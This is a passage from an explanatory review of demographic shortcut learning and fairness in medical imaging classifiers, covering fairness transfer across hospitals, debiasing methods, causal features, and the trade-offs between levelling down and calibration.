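The classifiers behaved as the shortcut explanation predicts. With the exaggerated link, weakening the encoding roughly halved the gap and slightly reduced accuracy.

The comparison between datasets also shows that encoding alone can be misleading. The researchers compared networks that encoded age equally well, with an average error of about nine years. Performance differed by only 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, but by 47% in those trained on the exaggerated data. Only the networks trained on the exaggerated data had learned a strong link between age and disease.

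Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut involving race in the Stanford data, where classifiers of enlarged hearts had larger gaps between Black and White patients when they encoded race more strongly (correlation 0.47). Some versions of the classifier were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

The test shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much of the gap it causes, and finding one doesn't rule out other causes. It can mislead if the encoding varies too little or if a group is too small to measure its error rates accurately. Reversing the adjustments for age may also damage features that the classifier needs for other reasons, so the researchers discarded versions with an AUC below 0.8.

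### Encoding and fairness in 3,456 models

In their 2024 study that considered sex as a cause of breast cancer, Yang and colleagues also used six X-ray collections to examine encoding on a much larger scale and test whether fairness carries over to other hospitals.

| Collection | Location | Images | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | Yes |
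| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | No |

The main experiment used networks trained on images from Boston. It covered four labels (no finding, effusion, pneumothorax and enlarged heart) and four attributes (age, race, sex, and race combined with sex). For each of the 16 pairs of label and attribute, the researchers tried six training methods with 12 settings each and trained every version three times, producing 3,456 models. The methods were standard training, two that rebalance or reweight groups, two that use an adversary to hide the attribute, and one that averages a network's weights over the course of training.

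Fairness here meant missing illness at equal rates across groups, measured by false positives for "no finding" and false negatives for the other labels. With standard training, these rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Balancing the test data by age, race and disease narrowed some gaps, but significant ones remained, so differences in how common the diseases were could not fully explain the gaps.

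Yang and colleagues then measured how well a new last layer could predict the attribute from each model's features. Models that encoded the attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation (R) was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.81 for enlarged hearts and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex.

The researchers take this as evidence that the classifiers used demographic shortcuts. The correlation of 0.82 is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the models differed in more than their encoding. A strong adversary, for example, can hide a patient's age and also obscure signs of disease. Encoding and the fairness gap could then fall together even if the classifier had never used age. Features that reveal a disease of old age also encode age, just as blond hair in CelebA reveals something about sex. The correlation also measures only how closely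 encoding and the gap move together, not how much the gap would shrink if a developer removed the encoding.

Brown and colleagues came closer to an experiment by deliberately varying the encoding while keeping the rest of the training set-up the same. Their results for age and race make it more likely that shortcuts caused part of the correlation. But they found that models with the same encoding could have very different gaps if the training data differed. A hospital therefore can't use a correlation among models trained in Boston to judge an unfamiliar model's fairness by how much that model encodes.

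### Fairness at the training hospital

Removing shortcuts worked well on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. With standard training, classifiers missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some models trained with group DRO or an adversary closed this gap while keeping almost the same AUC. Yang and colleagues found similar results for other labels and attributes, and for images of skin and eyes. The gaps for skin images were below 2 points, so there was little to correct, but a classifier of retinal disease had a gap of 43 points between two age groups.

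The improvement had drawbacks that AUC did not measure. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, which is the conflict described earlier. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. A doctor who relied on such a model's risk estimates might overtreat one group and undertreat another, even though the model missed illness equally often in both. The fairer models also had lower average precision, so a "no finding" result was less trustworthy overall.

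### Fairness at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues next tested the Boston models on the other five collections. Models with a higher AUC in Boston usually had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less consistently. For effusion, fairness across age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with fairness elsewhere. For pneumothorax, the correlation for fairness across combined sex and race groups was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

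The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another 3. It was at least 0.5 in the remaining 8, where fairness carried over reasonably well. A developer who knows only the results from the training hospital can't tell which of these cases they have. The evidence on race is also limited. Only Boston and Stanford recorded it, so every result about race for the Boston models at another hospital comes from Stanford.

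In one example, a network trained in the standard way at Stanford to predict "no finding" wrongly cleared ill men and ill women there at almost the same rate. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. In Boston, the same network missed illness more often in women than in men, by 3.2 percentage points.

To locate the change, Yang and colleagues used a simple identity:

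gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate

The share of ill patients whom the network wrongly cleared rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men. The 3.1-point difference accounts for nearly all of the new gap.

The calculation shows that the error rate changed within a single group, ill women. Makar and D'Amour's proof that separation protects against distribution shift assumes that this does not happen. The calculation doesn't show why the rate changed. The two hospitals differ greatly, with no finding in 10% of the Stanford images and 40% of those from Boston. The researchers also chose a separate cut-off for each dataset, which could account for some of the change.

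Such changes are probably common. Yang and colleagues found that, for most demographic groups, the collections differed significantly in how common the diseases were and in the images themselves. They conclude that developers' assurances that a model was fair when tested are not enough, and that hospitals need to keep monitoring the model after they start using it. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that Zhang, one of the lead researchers, also advises hospitals to train models on their own patients' data if they have enough of it.

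### Choosing a model for an unknown hospital

A developer often has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose using only results from the training hospital. They first excluded models whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best standard model. They then measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was at the new hospital than that of the fairest model available there.

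On average over 42 combinations of hospital, label and attribute, choosing the model whose features encoded the least information about the demographic attribute gave smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital. When the researchers instead took the fairest model from each training method, an adversarial method did best.

This result can help developers choose among finished models even if the link between encoding and unfairness is only a correlation, because that choice requires only a good predictor of unfairness. A possible explanation for the result is that a model can have equal error rates at one hospital because several biases happen to cancel out there, and they may not cancel out at another. A model that barely encodes sex has little information about sex that could bias its predictions at either hospital.

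Yang and colleagues report a P value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison between the two rules, which overstates the strength of the evidence. The test they used can't produce such a small value from 42 results, so they presumably applied it to the 1,000 random resamples drawn from those results. Drawing more resamples would have made the value even smaller without adding information. The 42 results also overlap, since many involve the same patients. Only 8 concern race, all of them at Stanford. The rule is a reasonable default, but it isn't guaranteed to work at a particular hospital.

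### Experiments with deliberately skewed data

Later studies have tested demographic shortcuts by building them into the training data, as Makar and D'Amour did with sex and pneumonia. These studies show more clearly that a network can use a demographic attribute, but not how often networks do so with ordinary data.

Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, applied the approach to brain scans. They confirmed that networks could identify a person's sex and race from MRI scans in three collections, then trained two types of network to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. In the skewed training sets, one sex or race was over-represented among the ill and the other among the healthy. The test sets reversed this pattern.

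Skewing the data by sex caused a marked drop in performance, especially in detecting Alzheimer's disease. Skewing it by race caused a smaller drop, but that test was also milder because the main dataset included only 85 Black people, too few to create an equally strong imbalance. One network did especially badly on Black people with Alzheimer's disease, but a shortage of examples could explain this just as well as a shortcut could.

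The researchers also tested whether the networks relied on brain regions that reveal sex or race. They ranked regions by their influence on each network, then compared how the rankings changed from the ordinary Alzheimer's network to the skewed one with how they changed from the ordinary network to one that predicted sex or race. The correlations between these changes ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 for sex, and for race were 0.32 in one type of network and 0.08 in the other.

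These figures exaggerate the similarity because both changes start from the same ranking, so any quirk in that ranking makes them look alike. A further test that allowed for this found a significant result in only three of the six comparisons. The fall in performance is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the maps of brain regions are.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways to remove such a shortcut. For one task, they trained networks to detect effusion in Stanford X-rays, using data in which sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. They tested each network on the ordinary test set, one with no link between sex and effusion, and one with the link reversed.

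Several of their methods use disentanglement, which divides a network's features into two parts. One part predicts effusion and the other predicts sex, and training penalises statistical dependence between them. The table includes two measures of this dependence, distance correlation and mutual information. Its last column shows how often a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the features meant for effusion; 50% is no better than guessing.

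| Method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, no link | AUC, reversed link | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

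When the link was reversed, a network trained the standard way did slightly worse than guessing. Training more often on the rare combinations recovered almost all of the lost performance. The best disentanglement methods did no better than this approach on the ordinary test and only 0.01 better on the reversed one, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

But the networks differed in how strongly they encoded sex. After rebalancing, a patient's sex could still be predicted from the effusion features 67% of the time, compared with 52% to 54% for the best disentanglement methods. The adversarial network encoded sex about as strongly as the rebalanced one, yet its AUC on the reversed test was 0.20 lower. This supports Glocker and colleagues' warning that how strongly a network encodes sex is a poor guide to how much it uses it. The AUC scores cover men and women together,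 so they measure robustness to a change in the link between sex and disease, not the fairness gap.

The adversary did a mediocre job in Müller and Berens's study, but in Yang and colleagues' study an adversarial method gave the fairest models at new hospitals. The two studies measured different things. Müller and Berens also used a much stronger link between the attribute and the disease, and with such a strong link an adversary may remove signs of disease along with signs of sex.

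Developers can also make demographic cues harder to detect without knowing anyone's race, age or sex. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, stretched, shrank and warped the training images. Networks trained on the altered X-rays encoded less demographic information. Gaps in error rate shrank by 5% of their original size between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, so most of each gap remained. Random distortion also changes what a network learns about disease, so the improvement may not have come entirely from weaker shortcuts.

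### Foundation models

Many developers now build classifiers by adapting a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images. If the model's features are biased, every classifier built on them could inherit the bias. *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an analysis of one chest X-ray model that found significant differences in its disease-related features between men and women and between Asian and Black patients.

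Training on more varied material has not removed the gaps in error rates. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in March 2025, examines a model trained on images and text. In the Boston data, the model wrongly cleared ill patients at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Both groups contained more than 25,000 images, so chance can't explain the difference.

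The model might use age as a shortcut, or disease might be harder to recognise in one of the groups. Women over 80 have different illnesses from women in their twenties and thirties, and their X-rays look different even when they are healthy. Researchers can't tell from the size of the gap which explanation is right. They would have to vary the model's encoding of age or test the model on women with similar illnesses, as they have done with smaller classifiers.

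## Objections: when removing a predictive feature makes a classifier worse

A shortcut helps predict the label in the training data, so removing it may deprive a classifier of useful information. Critics of debiasing argue that this loss can outweigh the benefit. Removing a feature can lower accuracy for some groups, and in many real datasets it doesn't improve performance in new settings either. Methods that equalise error rates can also do so by making predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other.

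### A feature that fills a gap in the data

A feature might seem useless if the other features already determine the label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give a small example in which removing such a feature still makes a model worse. Each case has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and the target is a number:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

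The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. It contains no information that z₁ and z₂ lack. The training data consist of a single case with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

Many sets of weights fit one case perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do for linear models.

- Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2. It has never seen z₂ differ from zero, so it gives z₂ no weight. The sum of squares is 4, and the model predicts 2z₁.
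- With s, the model can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which reduces the sum of squares to 2. It predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

The model with s therefore gives z₂ an implicit weight of α. The correct weight is 2, so that model is wrong by |α − 2|, whereas the model without s is wrong by 2. For a new case with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, the correct answer is 4.

| α | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
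|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 |

The training data contain no information about z₂, but s provides a guess. The guess is perfect when α is 2, better than no guess when α is between 0 and 4, and harmful otherwise.

The same guess can help one group and harm another. Suppose there is a third core feature, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. After training on one case in which only z₁ differs from zero, the model with s has implicit weights of 2, 2 and −2. It is exactly right about z₂ but wrong by 4 about z₃, while the model without s is wrong by 2 about each. Removing s therefore harms people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps people who differ mainly in z₃. (Khani and Liang's text reverses the two groups, but the weights they report give this result.)

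Khani and Liang also proved that removing s can raise the error even when the data are balanced, with s and the target unrelated in both the training and the test data. The effect depends on how s relates to the target in the directions that the training data do not cover, and developers can't determine this from the correlation alone.

### Who gained and who lost

To test whether real data behave the same way, Khani and Liang trained small networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick. They treated earrings as the spurious feature. One network received only the photographs, while the other also received an input indicating whether each person wore earrings. The table gives average accuracy over 50 repetitions.

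| People in the photographs | Share of people | With earrings note | Without note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Among 10,000 people, removing the note would add about 350 errors on those who wore both or neither and prevent about 250 on those who wore only one. Average accuracy fell by one point, but worst-group accuracy rose by almost 26 points. The result confirms that removing a shortcut can lower average accuracy, but it is poor evidence that doing so makes a classifier less fair. It also understates the effect of full removal, because the earrings were still visible in the photographs.

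The note also made the first network fragile. When Khani and Liang set the note to whichever value was worse for each photograph, the network's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7%.

The choice is harder in their test on toxic comments, where removing a feature lowered average accuracy but also reduced the differences in accuracy between identity terms. They took comments that contained any of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese", and trained one classifier on the full text and another on text with a placeholder in place of the term. Average accuracy was 90.1% with the full text and 89.0% with the placeholder. The share of toxic comments caught differed between terms by up to 70.1 percentage points with the full text and up to 28.4 with the placeholder. For non-toxic comments, the largest difference in accuracy between terms fell from 20.5 points to 1.8.

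Accuracy changed the most on comments containing "gay". It rose by 19 points on the non-toxic ones but fell by 40 on the toxic ones. The filter let through more innocent comments about gay people and also much more abuse. We can't tell from a smaller fairness gap whether gay users would prefer this filter.

Some of the loss was probably unavoidable. Khani and Liang found comments that were toxic when they referred to some groups but not others, so for these comments the identity term was part of the core feature. But some labels were biased. The comment "username is gay", for example, was labelled "toxic". Part of the loss in accuracy may have come from predictions that no longer matched labels like this.

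### Removing one shortcut at a time

Khani and Liang extended their linear example to two spurious features, s₁ and s₂. The model gives each a weight of 2/3 when both are available. Removing s₂ raises the weight of s₁ to 1, because the model now uses s₁ to partly make up for the missing s₂. Its predictions become more sensitive to changes in s₁ and less accurate for people for whom s₁ is misleading.

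This happens when the two cues overlap in the training data, so that either can partly replace the other. On CelebA, one network received notes on both hair colour and earrings, and another received only the earrings note. Without the hair colour note, accuracy on people who wore earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The network also depended slightly more on the earrings note. Setting that note to its worse value lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 15.4 for the network that received both notes.

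The effect was small, but it matters for any method that targets one known cue. Achara and colleagues found several distinct shortcuts in the same medical dataset, which suggests that a second cue will often be available. For example, a network that can no longer use a patient's sex might rely more on chest drains. After removing one cue, developers should therefore measure the model's dependence on the others again.

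### Recovering the lost accuracy

Khani and Liang propose a remedy that uses unlabelled data:

1. Train a model that uses the spurious feature on the labelled examples.
2. Use this model to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model, without the feature, on both sets.

In the linear case, the new model makes the same predictions as the first. The unlabelled examples show how s depends on the core features, so the new model can reproduce the effect of s without using it. In the small example, it would learn to give z₂ a weight of α. Changing s alone no longer affects the prediction, but if using s led the first model to a bad guess, the new model makes the same guess. In theory, self-training removes the direct dependence on s without making the model fairer.

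It worked better on CelebA. The new network's average accuracy was 83.2%, close to the 83.5% of the network with the note, and its accuracy in the worst cell was 58.7%, close to the 59.1% of the network without the note. On toxic comments, average accuracy rose only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The accuracy objection depends mainly on a shortage of labelled data. Khani and Liang trained both models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the label was the left digit and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. The difference between the models shrank as they added training examples. With enough varied data, the model can learn about z₂ directly and doesn't need the guess. The objection also assumes that the relationship between s and the core features will stay the same wherever developers use the model.

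### Do causal features generalise better?

If shortcuts are unstable and causes are stable, a model that uses only causes of the outcome should work better in new settings. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables rather than images, and each dataset covered several domains, such as different populations, so the researchers could train models on some and test them on others.

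For each task, they compared three sets of features. The causal set contained only features that almost certainly affect the outcome and that the outcome is unlikely to affect. The "arguably causal" set added less certain cases, and the full set contained every feature. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking counted as causal. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes may change how they eat. High blood pressure and heart disease were treated as effects of diabetes, so they appeared only in the full set.

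The researchers trained about 42,000 models for the main results and chose among them by accuracy on familiar data. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also fell less in the new domain, and this difference was significant in seven tasks. Specialised causal methods, including that of Arjovsky and colleagues, did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

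Errors in sorting the features probably don't explain this result. Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. Subsets did significantly better than the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. The subsets that did better all lacked the feature for the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. The one feature worth removing was therefore a cause of the outcome, since the skill a question tests clearly affects whether a student answers it correctly.

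The study is weaker evidence about shortcuts than about causes, because a feature that doesn't cause the outcome isn't necessarily a shortcut. Signs of pneumonia in an X-ray, for example, are effects of the disease, so a rule that kept only causes would remove the core feature. In the five of Nastl and Hardt's tasks where some features were clearly effects of the outcome, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. The causal sets were also often very small, with only 5 of 7,491 features for hospital mortality. In seven of the 16 tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

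### How much a correlation has to change

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that Nastl and Hardt's experiments could not have shown the advantage of causal features. In the three datasets with the largest differences in accuracy, many of the supposedly causal features, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between domains. For many of the non-causal features, that relationship barely changed. Either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features, or unmeasured common causes were distorting the relationships.

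Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a non-causal feature reversed its relationship with the outcome. A simplified version shows how large a change is necessary. Suppose that

y = x + k × r + noise

where x is the cause and r is the non-causal feature. All three terms on the right are independent, and x, r and the noise each have a variance of 1. In the training data, k is 1. A model with both features learns to predict x + r, while a causal model predicts x. If k then changes, the mean squared errors are 1 + (1 − k)² for the model with both features and 1 + k² for the causal model.

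| k in the new data | Error with both features | Error with the cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The non-causal feature is worth using as long as it keeps more than half of its original effect. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features had the advantage only under a strong shift. The two teams therefore agree on the theory but disagree about what follows from the real data. Nastl and Hardt think it is up to supporters of causal methods to find datasets in which those methods succeed.

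Nastl and Hardt suggest one reason why using all the features works so well. If all domains contain the same cases in different proportions, they argue, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the others. This is true if the proportions depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label, as in Makar and D'Amour's set of hospitals, where the association between a patient's sex and pneumonia varied from one hospital to another.

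### Accuracy on the line

Nastl and Hardt's finding fits a wider pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data usually also had higher accuracy on data from a different source. The models fall close to a straight line when the two accuracies are suitably rescaled and plotted against each other. The pattern held across network designs, training set sizes and training lengths, on data including satellite images and camera-trap photographs. It was weaker for some artificially distorted images and for the Camelyon tissue images.

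If this pattern were universal, developers could train the most accurate model without worrying about shortcuts. But the pattern can hold in a given test even when a classifier uses a shortcut. In the earlier worked example, the classifier that relied partly on patients' sex was more accurate than the one that used only signs of disease wherever sex matched the diagnosis in more than about 66% of patients. A test at a new hospital where the match rate had fallen from 95% to 80% would therefore seem to support accuracy on the line.

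*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular tests resemble the hospital with the 80% match rate. The data change, but not in a way that makes the spurious correlation very harmful, so the tests can't show the benefit of removing it. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says a test is useful only if the correlation reverses in the new data or becomes much weaker relative to the noise. When this condition holds, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data should not have a strong positive relationship.

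Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the widely used test sets they checked still showed accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they advise prioritising test sets without this pattern and not averaging results over datasets, since an average can hide the few that reveal a problem. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* also recommends looking for natural events that disrupt correlations, such as a pandemic.

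This criticism could become circular, because if researchers kept only the test sets on which the most accurate models failed, shortcuts would look harmful because of how the test sets were chosen. Salaudeen and colleagues avoid this in principle, since their condition concerns how the correlation changes rather than which model wins. But their criticism doesn't establish how often harmful changes happen in practice, only that success on the usual test sets is weak evidence that they are rare.

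### Failures hidden in the average

A harmful shift can also affect only some of the cases in a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset, recorded which new cases each model got right, and used an algorithm to select cases that made the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected cases as negative as possible. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

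| Dataset | Cases in the new data | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections and tested on images from Boston. The correlation was 0.86 over all the Boston images but −0.60 on the selected 77%. The models that did best overall must have gained more on the remaining images than they lost on the selected ones. They did worse on patients with certain pleural conditions or an enlarged area around the heart.

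An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers selected the cases using some models and checked the result on others. They also tested random subsets, where the correlation stayed strongly positive, and the most frequently misclassified cases, where it was weak. This suggests that the reversed subsets are not just collections of hard or mislabelled images.

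When in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are negatively correlated in a subset of the data, a shortcut is one possible explanation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also produce this correlation. To confirm that the models used a shortcut, researchers would have to identify the cue and change it.

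Testing on a new dataset can also miss a shortcut if the old and new data share it. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined how well such tests measure reliance on known shortcuts in models that answer questions about texts. Some of the new datasets gave a worse measure of robustness to these shortcuts than a simple test on data like the training data.

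Even when a harmful shift is certain, methods designed for new domains may help only in extreme cases. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports tests that added an artificial correlation to medical data and reversed it in the test set. The methods significantly outperformed ordinary training, which minimises average error, only when the correlation was so strong that the ordinary model relied on it entirely and did worse than chance. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained without the artificial correlation.

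The generalisation objection therefore holds only when a correlation is likely to keep its direction and most of its strength, as it apparently did in Nastl and Hardt's tables. A developer who expects this has good reason to use every feature. If the correlation might disappear or reverse, the developer has to decide how much everyday accuracy to give up to protect against that.

### Levelling down

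The fairness objection starts from the fact that equality is compatible with bad results for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier finds 90 of 100 ill men but only 70 of 100 ill women. Developers could equalise the false negative rates in either of these ways:

- **Lower the cut-off for women.** The classifier finds 20 more ill women but wrongly flags 60 more healthy ones, which adds 40 errors overall.
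- **Raise the cut-off for men.** The classifier misses 20 more ill men but wrongly flags 15 fewer healthy ones, which adds 5 errors overall.

An algorithm that searches for the most accurate classifier with equal false negative rates will return the second. The gap disappears, but 20 more men go undiagnosed and no woman benefits. This is called levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

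*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the problem to this combination of maximising accuracy and enforcing equality. Most fairness criteria require only that some rate be the same in each group, so maximising accuracy determines what that rate is. The paper names two exceptions, when the search fails to find the most accurate solution and when the model isn't flexible enough to treat the groups differently.

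Economists call a situation Pareto inefficient if someone could be made better off without making anyone worse off. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applies this idea to image classifiers trained to be fair. In the invented example, the levelled-down classifier is Pareto inefficient in how much illness it misses, because the original classifier found more ill men and just as many ill women.

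Khani and Liang's comment filter shows a similar pattern in real data. The differences between identity terms shrank, but probably partly because the filter caught much less abuse containing "gay". The filter also treated innocent comments containing the word more fairly, so the change wasn't levelling down in every respect.

One reply is that the fault lies in the accuracy measure, which counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed illness counts as two errors, lowering the women's cut-off adds 60 − 40 = 20 to the error total, while raising the men's adds 40 − 15 = 25. The algorithm would then lower the women's cut-off, which helps women, rather than raise the men's. Levelling down is therefore more likely when developers use plain accuracy for a task where the two kinds of error have very different consequences.

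Another reply is to stop requiring equality between groups. Barrainkua and colleagues note that reducing accuracy is often unacceptable in healthcare, where the duty to do no harm applies, and that developers there may instead minimise the error of the worst-off group. A method that does this, such as group DRO, can still make the better-served group worse off, but missing more ill men improves its objective only if this reduces error in the worst-off cell.

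Levelling down is therefore an objection to enforcing equal rates, but not necessarily to removing a shortcut. In the earlier worked example, switching to the classifier based on signs of disease missed more ill women but far fewer ill men. An auditor needs each group's error rates before and after the change to distinguish this from levelling down, because the gap between the groups looks the same in both cases.

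### Why separation and calibration conflict

Even a classifier that doesn't level anyone down may have to choose between kinds of fairness. Suppose that 30% of men and 10% of women in a hospital have a disease, and that a classifier finds 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, whatever their sex. It satisfies separation. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it gives these results:

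| | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Share of flagged patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| Women | 80 | 90 | 47% |

A flag is less reliable for women than for men, because the same error rates apply to different proportions of ill and healthy people. To make flags equally reliable while still finding 80% of the women who are ill, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 23 healthy women, or 2.6% of them. The false positive rate for men would still be 10%, which violates separation.

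A short proof extends the result to risk scores. Let p be the share of a group who are ill, a the average score of its ill members and b the average score of its healthy members. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal the share who are ill:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Separation requires a and b to be the same in both groups. The equation can be rearranged as b + (a − b) × p = p, which holds for two different values of p only if b is 0 and a is 1. Every ill person then has a score of 100% and every healthy person a score of 0%. So when the disease is more common in one group than in the other, only a perfect classifier can satisfy both separation and calibration by group.

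The conflict also appeared in practice in Yang and colleagues' X-ray models, where smaller gaps in error rates went with larger differences in calibration. Even a classifier that uses only signs of disease can't satisfy both criteria, so violating one doesn't prove that a classifier uses a demographic cue.

But the two criteria behave differently when the population changes. Suppose the invented classifier moves to a hospital where 20% of both sexes are ill, and its error rates stay the same and equal for both sexes. A flag is then right 67% of the time for both, because the difference in reliability at the first hospital came from men and women there having different rates of disease. This favours separation for a classifier that many hospitals will use, at least if the disease looks the same everywhere. Calibration matters more when a doctor at one hospital uses the estimated risk to decide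 on treatment. Doctors there could adjust the risks to local rates of disease, but if they then treated everyone above the same risk, they would again miss a larger share of ill women than of ill men.

### Testing fairness methods with and without a shift

Researchers often disagree about whether a fairness method works, because they test it against different goals. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) divides the research by goal and concentrates on methods that remove information about a protected attribute from a network's features, often with an adversary.

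| Goal | Test data | Can removing the information help? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates across groups | Usually like the training data | Yes, but perhaps by levelling down |
| Best possible performance for each group | Like the training data | No |
| Good performance without the training data's bias | Free of that bias | Sometimes |

The "no" in the table matches the proof by Jones and Glocker described earlier. The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps only information that helps predict the label. Whatever a method removes was therefore useful in the training data, and it is just as useful in test data with the same distribution.

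The proof applies to an ideal model with unlimited data and doesn't give the size of the loss. The loss can be very small, which may be why some of Yang and colleagues' models closed their fairness gaps with almost no drop in AUC. In Khani and Liang's example, the core features contain all the information in the spurious feature, so removing the spurious feature would cause no loss with unlimited data. The loss occurred because there was too little data to learn from the core features.

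Jones and colleagues tested an adversarial method for removing information about a protected attribute on 11 combinations of medical image dataset and attribute. Their 660 training runs also covered standard training and another removal method. When the training and test data came from the same source, the adversarial method never clearly improved accuracy for either group, and it sometimes lowered it considerably. The largest losses occurred where the attribute was hardest to detect in the images. They suggest that in these cases the signs of the attribute are more closely entangled with the signs of disease, so the method removes both.

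They then biased the training data for one group and tested on unaltered data, to see whether the method helped under a distribution shift. They did this in three ways:

- **Presentation:** they corrupted the group's images.
- **Prevalence:** they left out some of the group's cases, which changed how common the disease appeared to be.
- **Annotation:** they gave some of the group's cases the wrong label.

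The method improved accuracy for the affected group only when the bias was in presentation and the attribute was easy to detect. It helped little with the other two kinds of bias, and it did substantial harm where the attribute was hard to detect. Across all three kinds, the change in accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.6, for each group, with how easily a network could detect the attribute.

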